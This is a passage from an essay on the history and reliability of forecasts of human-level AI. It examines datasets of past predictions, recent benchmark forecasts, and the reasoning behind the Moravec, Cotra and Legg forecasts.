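The argument that early optimism has been exaggerated is stronger for the most extreme quotation. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, and later called the quotation made up. The article is unreliable in other ways. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and imagined the robot exploring the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky recalled that he had really agreed with McCarthy at the time that success might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky saying so dates from 1981. Nobody can be sure what he expected in 1970. This matters because the other famous predictions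 allowed a decade or more, and only this one comes close to calling human-level AI imminent.

Only about a quarter of respondents to a 1972 survey were as optimistic as Simon or Minsky. The survey covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, who were asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of those who answered, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. Well over half chose periods that have now ended, but the largest group chose dates after 2022.

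Some well-placed people had doubts at the time. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had attended the Dartmouth meeting, and in 1963 he wrote that machines cleverer than people were a long way off, if they ever came. At a 1961 panel, Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long attack on the methods then in use. Muehlhauser judges that the attack was largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Most early papers in the field contained nothing about timing.

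Muehlhauser also asked whether he would have believed the optimists at the time. He guesses that he might have if he had read for fewer than 15 hours and talked mainly with people like Simon and Minsky, but that after more than 40 hours he would have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He admits that hindsight makes this hard to judge. Still, some of the optimists' reasons were weak enough to question in 1960. One was that great chess depends on the same principles as all other intelligent behaviour, though anyone could have pointed to brilliant chess players who were otherwise unexceptional.

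Predictions of imminent human-level AI became rare for a time. The excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to one narrow task, and AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn that expectations were too high. When Muehlhauser examined the largest collection of published predictions, it held only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992.

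### Ninety-five predictions

That collection began when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), co-founded by Yudkowsky and then called the Singularity Institute, commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI. They found 257 made since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used the 95 that gave a timeline for human-level AI.

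To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each to one date. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median when a source reported several experts. If someone gave a date only for a superhuman machine, or for one slightly below human level, he used that date unchanged. These rules are reasonable, but they discard a lot of information. A forecaster who said "between 2020 and 2100" is recorded the same way as one who was sure of 2060. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be converted to dates fifty years apart, though the two speakers probably meant much the same thing.

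Predictions of human-level AI often differed by fifty years, so many of them must be badly wrong, whatever happens. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in about 15 to 25 years. Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 "expert" predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 "non-expert" ones (39%) put it 16 to 25 years away. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from those that had failed.

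The comparison with failed predictions proves less than it seems to. In 2012, a prediction could have failed only if its date had already passed, so the fifteen failures were bound to be mostly short-range predictions. A 1965 prediction that AI was sixty years away could not be among them, however poor the reasons for it. No prediction could have succeeded by then either, because there was no human-level AI. The median date in the original collection was 2030, so as of 2026, at least half of the 95 predictions can't yet be counted as failures.

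The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported that the published spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. It had a column for how each person had reached the prediction, and one possible entry was "expert authority", which seems to have meant that the prediction relied on an expert's unexplained judgment. Exactly 62 predictions had that label, the same as the number of supposed experts, and the other 33 matched the number of supposed non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the label had been mistaken for a record of who was an expert.

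As a result, an AI researcher who gave an argument for his date could count as a non-expert, while a journalist who repeated what researchers had told him counted as an expert. The expert group included Darrach but not Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build a general intelligence. Five people, including Good and Kurzweil, appeared in both groups, so the paper was partly comparing people with themselves. Grace thought that about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group, not counting those with other problems, but she did not have time to redo the analysis with a proper classification.

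Armstrong regrouped the predictions by the forecasters' line of work, using AI Impacts' edited version of the collection. Of the people working specifically on general AI, 54% put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 47% of futurists, 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of everybody else. The preference for dates 10 to 25 years ahead is still there, but weaker. These percentages are based on very few people, though. AI Impacts counts 13 researchers in general AI, so 54% of them is seven people.

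In predictions made since 2000, the median predicted date for human-level AI was 2033 among researchers in general AI and 2051 among other AI researchers. People working on general AI may know more about how close it is, or people who think it is close may be more likely to work on it. We can't tell from these predictions which explanation is right.

The collection is also a poor sample of opinion. After AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and other doubtful entries and added a few predictions, it contained 65. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of those came from three sources: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Yudkowsky belonged to the circle of futurists, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website that MIRI had created.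 Searchers with contacts among other researchers might have found quite different predictions.

People who volunteer a prediction also tend to be more optimistic than people who answer a survey. When AI Impacts compared similar groups, about half of the surveys gave later dates than the public statements did, typically by around a decade, and most of the rest gave similar dates. The median prediction in the whole collection was for 30 years ahead, and all six predictions from before 1980 were for less than that, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. But a larger early survey was not unusually optimistic, according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, so the six are better evidence of who chose to make public predictions than of what researchers thought.

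### Always twenty years away

AI Impacts found that the year in which someone made a prediction had little to do with how far ahead they placed human-level AI (the correlation was 0.13). This is consistent with the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away, which implies that forecasters are not learning anything. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of each other, too short a period to show a long trend.

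It can be rational to keep predicting that human-level AI is the same number of years away. Suppose a forecaster believes that it depends on one missing idea, and that each year there is a 3.5% chance of somebody having it. She will think human-level AI more likely than not within twenty years. If twenty years pass without the idea and she still thinks the annual chance is 3.5%, she will make the same forecast again. But she can't claim to have seen AI getting closer, because if she had been measuring progress towards a fixed goal, her estimate of the time left would have shrunk.

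A less charitable explanation is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. In 2007 Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine named this the Maes-Garreau law, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau, and published a list of predictions that seemed to fit it. This is plausible for people who hoped that advanced AI would let them upload their minds. But the list misrepresented several people's views. It gave 2004 for Bostrom, who had spread his probability over the whole twenty-first century and beyond. It gave the early end of a range for Yudkowsky, who had since disowned that range, and 2070 for Minsky, who had also said "5 to 500" years.

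The Maes-Garreau law holds that people tend to predict AI will arrive shortly before they expect to die. Armstrong and Sotala tested it on 55 predictions from people whose life expectancy they could estimate. Twelve of them, or 22%, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, before or after. If predictions were spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after it, about 17% would fall in that window. If the law were true, older people should also predict shorter waits, since they have less time left. AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (−0.017). Some individuals may still predict what they hope for, but this bias does not explain the predictions as a group.

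### Predictions that were too slow

All the failed predictions so far expected human-level AI too early. Since about 2021, forecasters have more often underestimated progress, though on narrower questions. That year Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on two tests, MATH and MMLU. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), progress was much faster than they expected, and the forecasters in his follow-up contest for 2023 underestimated it again. In mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, surveyed machine-learning experts predicted that it would take years for an AI to write a high-school history essay.

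The best-documented case is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 for 169 people. Some were experts in the subjects concerned, and others were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The institute has since scored 38 of the 172 questions, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Four of the outcomes concerned what AI could do:

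| What happened | Chance given by experts | Chance given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

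An event with a 2.3% chance will sometimes happen, so no single row shows that the superforecasters were unreasonable. The four results were not independent, because a stretch of fast progress in language models would raise them all. They are therefore closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, which would have been damning. The same people did not underestimate technological progress in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times the actual amount.

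In a more recent forecast, experts underestimated AI by only a few test problems. In late 2025 the institute asked a panel of experts about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33% on one set of the problems, reaching the level expected for 2030 years early. But a reader commented that this set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, about three more than a score of 14% would require.

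The panel did not do much better in spring 2026, when the institute asked how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. It measured a task's length by the time a skilled person would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters, up from the 1.5 hours AI had already reached. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, answers were still coming in when METR, the organisation that measures this, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The median forecasts therefore allowed for less than half an hour of further improvement in the remaining seven months.

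Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey in which 421 people had predicted that year's results. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about a test of machine-learning research. They underestimated the result on a cybersecurity test (62% predicted, 82% actual) and overestimated it on a software test (88% predicted, 80.9% actual). Their largest error was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to be $16 billion but which came to $30.4 billion.

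These forecasters came mostly from the audience of a newsletter about AI, and half of them expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this by 2030 predicted the year's results no better than those who expected it later, so the survey gives no reason to trust the earlier forecasts over the later ones. Two people can agree about next year's test scores and disagree by decades about human-level AI, if one thinks the tests measure progress towards it and the other doesn't. The 2022 tournament included a more direct test of this disagreement, which is whether Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts gave that a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

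### They were always wrong, so they are wrong now

Many people dismiss new announcements by saying that researchers have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s and have always been wrong. Muehlhauser had encountered a milder argument, that the field has repeatedly overpromised, so today's forecasts are probably too optimistic as well. Armstrong and Sotala thought recent predictions might well share the errors of earlier ones, but they concluded that everyone should be much less certain about dates. That is different from expecting AI later, because a forecaster who was sure of 2050 and becomes less sure has to give more weight to 2030 as well as to 2100.

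Every prediction of human-level AI whose date has passed has been wrong, as must be true until it arrives. We would see the same failures whether it was two years away or eighty, so we can't tell from them alone how close it is.

In chess, the ratings of computer programs, which had been climbing for decades, were a better guide to how close machines were to beating the world champion than the record of failed forecasts. Simon's forecast of a computer champion failed in 1967, and in April 1997 it was still true that such forecasts had always been wrong. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov the next month.

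But the failures do count against the methods that produced them. If a smoke alarm goes off every week in a house that has never caught fire, its next alarm shouldn't change the owner's estimate of whether there is a fire. Similarly, if a forecaster's method has failed repeatedly, neither his new prediction nor his past failures should change our estimate of when human-level AI will arrive.

Past failures count against a new prediction if it depends on the same method. The early optimists saw machines play games and prove theorems, and inferred that the rest of intelligence would follow. In 1982 a writer in *Fortune* called this the "first-step fallacy", the assumption that success with a simple system is a first step towards a practical, intelligent one. Others calculated when computers would match the brain's processing power and assumed that intelligence would come with it, but didn't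 show that this could happen without new ideas. Anyone who claims in 2026 that human-level AI is imminent because of one astonishing demonstration, or because the hardware is now powerful enough, is repeating arguments that have failed before.

A forecast that extrapolates from measured performance across many kinds of task differs from Simon's 1965 prediction, because nobody then had the measurements to make one. It could still fail in much the same way if the tests turn out to be easier than the work they are supposed to represent. But a critic has to show this about the particular tests, and citing Simon's failed prediction is not enough to do so.

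The record also contains few failed predictions that human-level AI was imminent. Most old predictions put it at least ten years away, most often about twenty, so they can't show how often people are wrong when they predict it within five years. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) complain in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking anyone's calibration. The shortage is worse for claims of imminence.

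Enthusiasts can make the same mistake in reverse, by concluding from the expert panel's past misses that its date for AGI must be too late. The institute's panel gives an 80% chance that most of its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median date of 2050 if they do. It has underestimated how well AI would do on programming problems, and perhaps how long a task AI could complete. Those misses are a good reason to distrust the panel when it expects a measured trend to slow down within a year or two. They are a much weaker reason to think 2050 is too late, because that date depends on whether AI can do the parts of people's jobs that nobody has yet measured.

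## What separates a reasoned prediction from speculation?

Nobody can yet check whether the expert panel's median date of 2050 for AGI is right, but anyone can examine the reasoning behind a forecast on the day it appears. Six questions do most of the work:

1. What event does the forecaster predict, and what rule will decide whether it has happened?
2. How likely does the forecaster think it is by each of several dates?
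3. What has somebody measured that bears on it?
4. Why should a change in that measurement lead to the event?
5. What should we see earlier if the forecast is right?
6. What would change the forecaster's mind?

Forecasts range from speculation, where the forecaster can answer none of the six questions, to reasoned prediction, where the forecaster can answer all of them. Most fall in between, so it helps to know which questions a forecaster can't answer.

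### Good and bad answers

Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 names a clear event, and Armstrong and Sotala think anyone can check it as worded. People could still argue about what counts as passing, but Kurzweil addressed that in 2002 when he made a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Under its rules, three judges interview each candidate for two hours. The 2007 prediction by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, of an "Omega point" in 2040 is harder to check. A reader has to study his paper to work out what would count as an Omega point and, more importantly, what wouldn't.

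Claims that AI is impossible can also turn out to be weaker than they seem when someone asks what we would observe if they were true. In 2008, for example, Bruce Edmonds used mathematical results known as the "no free lunch" theorems to argue that no intelligence can do better than average in every possible circumstance. As Armstrong and Sotala point out, this could be true even if a machine beat every human in every situation a human will ever meet.

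A predicted date can leave out how likely the forecaster thinks it is. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told an audience at Stanford that AGI was "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year" (Marcus, 2026, *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*). He gave no probability, so his listeners could not tell how bold the claim was. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, was clearer in 2022. She gave transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. She therefore expected the chance to rise fastest in the 2030s, and left a 40% chance that transformative AI would not arrive by 2050.

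Gordon Moore's 1965 prediction is a model for predicting a measured quantity. He counted the components on computer chips and projected the count forward. I. J. Good's predicted date of 1978 for human-level AI came from his feelings. Armstrong and Sotala list it alongside a prediction that Armstrong made the same way in 2007. Predictions like these may be well informed, but other people can't examine the feelings behind them.

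Most forecasts fail at the link between what they measure and the event they predict. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish grind, which is hard work and money, from insight, which is a new idea. People predict grind fairly well. For example, video game makers often miss their release dates, but seldom by a ridiculous margin. It is much harder to predict when an insight will come, so a forecaster who expects AI to come from grind has to show that it needs no insight. Those who say that AI will arrive when computers match the brain's speed usually skip this step.

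Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 study of brain emulation was better reasoned. Brain emulation means scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer. A good enough copy should do what the brain does even if nobody understands why, so the remaining work is mostly building better scanners and faster computers. Researchers have failed to simulate a worm from its wiring diagram, so a good enough copy may be hard to make. Still, critics could test Sandberg and Bostrom's argument, and simulations of simpler brains would show along the way whether the approach was working.

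Armstrong and Sotala (2012) chose the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as their example of insight. They thought its age hinted that nobody was about to prove it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had produced with the company's model Claude. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the communities behind Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, have verified it. He quotes Yudkowsky's view that, over three decades, people had named this result more often than any other as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

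A sign is useful if someone names it beforehand, and more useful if they also say how far ahead of the event it should come. The Riemann proof meets the first condition better than the second. Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. But VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. If someone had predicted in 2016 that human-level AI would follow such a proof within three years, that forecast would now be worth watching. A sign picked out afterwards is much less useful. Hassabis said in May 2026 that the AI agents already in use were essentially a practice run for AGI, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He may be right,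 but he took no risk by choosing a sign that had already appeared.

In January 2026 Hassabis estimated that AGI was five to ten years away. By October he had moved his estimate to 2028 or 2029 and said "I'm updating nearer and nearer". It is reasonable to revise a date when the evidence changes, but he didn't say what would move it back. Marcus expects no AGI this decade, and his forecast is easier to test because he endorses the reasons Hassabis gave in January. Hassabis said then that AI could not produce a new theory of physics on the scale of general relativity or a new genre of art, and that robots lagged far behind human bodies. If a machine devised such a theory by itself, one of Marcus's reasons would no longer hold.

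### Types and methods

Armstrong and Sotala sort predictions in two ways, by what they claim and by how the forecaster reached them. They distinguish four types of claim:

- Timelines and outcome predictions say when something will happen, as Turing did when he estimated how well machines would do at his test by 2000.
- Scenarios say what will follow if certain conditions hold. Robin Hanson argued in 1994 that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were cheap to run and easy to copy.
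- Plans say that a course of action will succeed if someone takes it, as with brain emulation.
- Issues and metastatements concern obstacles, or the field as a whole. The physicist David Deutsch claimed in 2012 that AI would need a fundamentally new understanding of knowledge.

Only a timeline has to answer all six questions. Hanson's argument doesn't need a date, since it could be sound even if nobody ever builds such an AI. Repeating a scenario as if it were a timeline causes confusion. On Halloween 2009, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind the following year, ended a talk with a slide about the early 2020s. According to Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, the slide listed three assumptions and two conclusions Legg drew from them. Someone could accept that the conclusions followed and still think the assumptions unlikely.

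The methods on the list are causal models, which work forwards from known causes; non-causal models, which extend a trend without explaining it; the outside view, which treats AI as one of a class of similar cases; philosophical argument; expert authority; and non-expert authority. Once we know which method someone used, we know what to question. If they extend a trend, we should ask how it is linked to human-level AI. If they take the outside view, we should ask why AI belongs in the class they chose, and if they rely on authority, we should ask whether anybody has measured anything. Kurzweil combined several methods, so critics who attacked only his use of Moore's Law left much of his argument unanswered.

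*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, a later paper by Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, examines five well-known cases and concludes that models do better than expert judgement and that experts are generally too confident. That is a reason to prefer a forecast based on an explicit model, even a crude one.

A model that only extends a trend may rely on assumptions its maker never noticed. To find them, Armstrong and Sotala suggest changing some part of history that the model ignores and asking whether its forecast would still have been right. Moore's Law does well on this test, since it seems to need little more than a market economy and no great catastrophe. A forecast based on the price of computing for neural networks might do less well. If video games had never become popular, cheap graphics chips would probably have come later, and the forecast would have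 been wrong for a reason unrelated to AI.

### Moravec's ten trillion operations

Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* contains the best-known estimate of how much computing a mind needs. He started with the retina, because scientists understood its calculations better than those of any other part of the brain. He estimated how many operations a second a computer would need to do the retina's job, scaled that up to the whole brain, and got 10 trillion. If computers kept improving at the same rate, he wrote, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. He later settled on a figure of 100 trillion operations a second.

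The two prices are consistent with a steady halving every eighteen months. A fall from $10 million to $1,000 is 10,000-fold, or about 13 halvings in 20 years. This steady fall also limits the effect of errors in the estimate. If the brain needs ten times as much computing as Moravec thought, the hardware arrives only about five years later.

Yudkowsky attacked this reasoning in 2021 in an imaginary conversation with Moravec. The date of human-level AI, he argued, depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they need given what they know. In symbols, let *C(t)* be the computing available in year *t*, *K(t)* the state of knowledge, and *R(K)* the computing that people need at that level of knowledge. Human-level AI becomes possible in the first year when

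*C(t)* ≥ *R(K(t))*.

Moravec had a graph of *C* but not of *K*. For *R* he used the brain's computing, which is correct only if engineers are exactly as efficient as evolution. They might need much more computing because they know too little, or much less because evolution's designs are inefficient. Yudkowsky was confident that skilled enough builders would need less, but that doesn't help predict the date, since nobody knows when builders will become that skilled.

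He also argued that the same method would justify absurd predictions. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when we can supply a computer with 20 watts. The comparison is a little unfair, because computing is surely more relevant to thinking than electricity is. But a forecaster who makes this objection has to explain how much more relevant it is, which again requires the missing quantity *R*.

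Chess shows that *R* can be hard to determine, because the amount of computing that knowledge can replace depends on how well the machine has to perform. One reader of the exchange estimated that modern chess software could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computing that the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning more than a thousandfold. By that measure, hardware mattered more. But if the goal is to play as well as the best programs of 2015, software looks more important, because the old programs could barely reach that level on any hardware.

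Several readers replied that Yudkowsky had misread Moravec's dates. Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec predicts human-level AI in about 2010, but the real Moravec said only that a supercomputer would be fast enough by then. One reader cited a passage in the book about "human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028. Another thought that passage was about the power of a personal computer, and found that Moravec expected machines to surpass people in every important way within fifty years, by 2038. On either reading, Moravec allowed time for the software, because he thought research could really begin only once the hardware was cheap enough for many people to use.

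The readers seem to be right about the dates, and Moravec's forecast of the 2020s or 2030s is certainly more sensible than the dates Yudkowsky was giving a decade later. One critic added that it is hard to dismiss a method as never working without naming one that did better. But the correction doesn't answer the objection, because Moravec allowed a delay for the software and had no measurements to show how long it should be. *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) reports that in late 2009 a personal computer with two high-end graphics cards could do about 10 trillion operations a second. That speed applied only to one kind of arithmetic, and the machine would have cost more than $1,000. Still, by Moravec's own figure for the computing power needed, the hardware reached the desktop some twenty years early, and nobody knew how to make it think.

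### Biological anchors

Cotra tried to fill the gaps in this kind of argument in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. She asked how much computing it takes to train a mind, rather than to run one as Moravec had asked, and when somebody would be able to afford it.

She first estimated *R*, the computing required with the algorithms of 2020. Since nobody knew this figure, she used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The lowest assumes that training an AI takes as much computing as a human brain does while growing up. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for about a billion seconds (roughly thirty years), that comes to 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The highest assumes that training has to repeat the work of evolution, which she estimated at about 10<sup>41</sup> operations. She gave most of the weight to anchors in between, which are based on how much data a neural network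 of roughly the brain's size would need. Those estimates depend on how long the network has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. She assigned a 10% probability to the possibility that all the anchors were too low.

For the growth of knowledge, *K*, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the required computing every two or three years. She then estimated how quickly computing would get cheaper and how much companies would be willing to spend. Combining all of this gave her a median of about 2050 for transformative AI.

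Her anchors are 17 powers of ten apart, so the result depends heavily on the weights she gave them, which were her own judgement. Yudkowsky thought the whole exercise repeated Moravec's mistake, because the amount of computing that evolution used is a poor guide to how much engineers will need. Her defenders answered that when a forecaster is unsure of a quantity, spreading probability over its possible values is better than leaving it out. Their argument seems stronger, provided that readers look at the spread, but many looked only at the median.

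In an essay on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander credits Cotra with foreseeing that more computing would produce much more capable AI, and says she was mostly right when her contemporaries challenged her assumptions. He also thinks her date in the 2050s is no longer plausible, and that serious discussion now covers dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

Much of the error seems to come from underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. Epoch AI later estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard halves about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement falls about 33,000-fold in ten years, compared with 16-fold under Cotra's assumption of a halving every two and a half years. That difference of about 2,000 times is enough to move a forecast by many years, although Epoch AI's figure is based on how well models predict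 text and may not apply to everything a human-level AI must do.

Cotra had moved her median to about 2040 by August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. One reason was that she had lowered her bar for transformative AI, deciding that AI able to automate AI research would probably be enough. She wrote that the changes came largely from further thought and conversation, and less from events in the world. People should revise their forecasts when they find a better argument, but if two years of reflection can move a median by a decade, the original date was less certain than the length of the analysis behind it made it look.

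The great advantage of her report is that critics could find out which of its numbers was wrong. If Moravec's date proves too early, we will learn little more than that he allowed too little time for the software.

### Legg's forecast

Legg wrote in December 2009 that for the past ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AI in 2025. That year he tried to be more exact. His most likely year was still 2025, his average was 2028, and he was 90% sure it would come between 2018 and 2036.

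Legg's prediction used one measured quantity, the speed of the world's fastest computers over fifty years. He concluded from it that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore". That left the algorithms, for which he relied on brain research. Neuroscientists had found that the brain uses a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and that it closely resembles methods engineers had already invented. Legg thought each such discovery narrowed the range of designs researchers had to search. The hard part was the cortex, and he admitted that neuroscientists probably wouldn't be much help with it for at least five years. He guessed that within ten years machine-learning researchers would have models good enough to take its place.

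This is a real argument about the link, and better than anything Moravec offered, but it doesn't justify being 90% sure of an eighteen-year window. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the future of AI, made this objection in the comments. He asked whether other people with similar knowledge would give similar dates, and if not, why Legg was so sure they were wrong. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both fields roughly agreed with him, but admitted that this was probably a biased sample. When Shulman named an expert in both AI and neuroscience who strongly disagreed, the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, Legg replied that cognitive science usually seemed speculative to him. That may explain why he disagreed with Tenenbaum, but it doesn't justify his confidence in the window.

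Legg also named some earlier signs. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second by 2020, and one did in 2022. At the end of 2011 he predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. This system would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learnt, and could solve simple new problems. No single system clearly fitted that description by the end of 2019. Perhaps the closest early candidate was DeepMind's Gato, which in 2022 could chat, describe pictures, play games and control a robot arm, but could not hear. Both signs came a little late, which was a reason to move his dates back by a few years but not by decades.

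Legg has since improved his definition of the event. He defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* (2025) reports that he expects full AGI, which would match even exceptional human achievements, three to six years later. To decide whether a system qualifies, he would first test it on a wide range of typical tasks and then let people spend months looking for one that it fails. In 2009 he predicted that sceptics would deny human-level AI had happened when it did, but he offered no test, and without an agreed one their denial would have been justified.

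Legg's estimate hardly changed for years. In October 2023 he still gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 and said he wouldn't be surprised if it hadn't arrived by then (IT之家's *Google DeepMind co-founder: 50% chance of achieving AGI by 2028*, 2023). In September 2026 he was "comfortable" with the same figure and thought it premature to say that AGI had arrived (CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*). In November, Inc. Russia reported that he had raised his estimate to 65%.

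Legg's forecast held steady for fifteen years and then moved a little, although his original curve implied that the odds of AGI by 2028 should fall as the years passed without it. At the end of 2011 he described his forecast as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates. Its peak was at 2025 and its average at 2028. If the curve starts on the day he wrote, half of its probability falls before about the end of 2026. Legg agreed that AGI had not arrived by late 2026, which ruled out that half. The rest of the curve gave only about a 15% chance of AGI by the start of 2028, or 27% by the end of that year. To keep saying 50%, he must have become steadily more optimistic as the date approached. He may have had excellent reasons, since AI improved enormously in those years, but repeating the same number hid the change.

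Moravec and Legg answer the six questions as follows:

| | Moravec, 1988 | Legg, 2009–2011 | Legg, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event and rule | Human equivalence; no rule | Roughly human level; no rule | Minimal AGI; test in two stages |
| Dates and probabilities | Dates only | A full distribution | One date with one probability |
| Measured quantity | Price of computing | Speed of the fastest computers | None reported |
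| Link to the event | An estimate from the retina; software left open | Brain research as a guide to design | None reported |
| Earlier signs | Cheap, fast hardware | Supercomputer speed by 2020; proto-AGI by 2019 | None reported |
| What would change his mind | A halt in the hardware trend | Not stated, though he reviewed it yearly | Not stated |

Moravec made a reasoned prediction about hardware and added a speculative one about AI. Legg's 2009 forecast was reasoned but overconfident. His latest forecast states more clearly what he is predicting, but it gives the public much less to examine. Inc. Russia connects his move to 65% with the month's results in mathematics and physics, but proving the Riemann hypothesis is not a task that most people typically do, so he would have to explain why such a proof makes *minimal* AGI more likely.

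### Good reasons and right answers

Cotra's report answers more of the six questions than Legg's post does, but her date now looks worse than his. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, Legg's prediction will have been about two decades closer than Cotra's.

That wouldn't show that he reasoned better. If fifty people each picked a year at random between 2010 and 2059, the chance that at least one of them would pick 2028 is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%, and that person would later seem prescient. Legg wasn't picking at random, and he deserves credit for expecting computing to matter so much when many researchers did not. But we remember his forecast partly because it has held up so well, and we have forgotten most of the others.

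A forecaster can also answer all six questions while knowing very little, because it is easy to invent a probability for each of ten dates or to choose an early sign that would appear whether or not the forecast was right. The questions can help a reader find the invented parts, as they did with the weights in Cotra's report, but they can't supply the knowledge the forecaster lacks.

They also favour forecasts about steady progress, because steady progress can be measured. A week before Alpöge published his proof, forecasters expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035, according to Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes. Their reasoning may have been sound. If McCarthy was right that human-level AI needs new ideas, careful forecasters could be just as wrong about when it will arrive.

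## How strong must the evidence be?

If human-level AI needs ideas that nobody has had yet, a forecaster can't measure how far away it is. But she can estimate how likely a long search is to succeed in the next few years, given that it has failed so far. From this estimate, called a prior, she can work out how much evidence she would need before calling human-level AI more likely than not. This puts a number on the saying, popularised by the astronomer Carl Sagan, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

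The calculation is easiest in odds. A claim with a 20% chance of being true has odds of 1 to 4. A *Bayes factor* is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this factor gives the new odds, so evidence with a factor of 4 would turn odds of 1 to 4 into even odds, or 50%.

### Counting the years of failure

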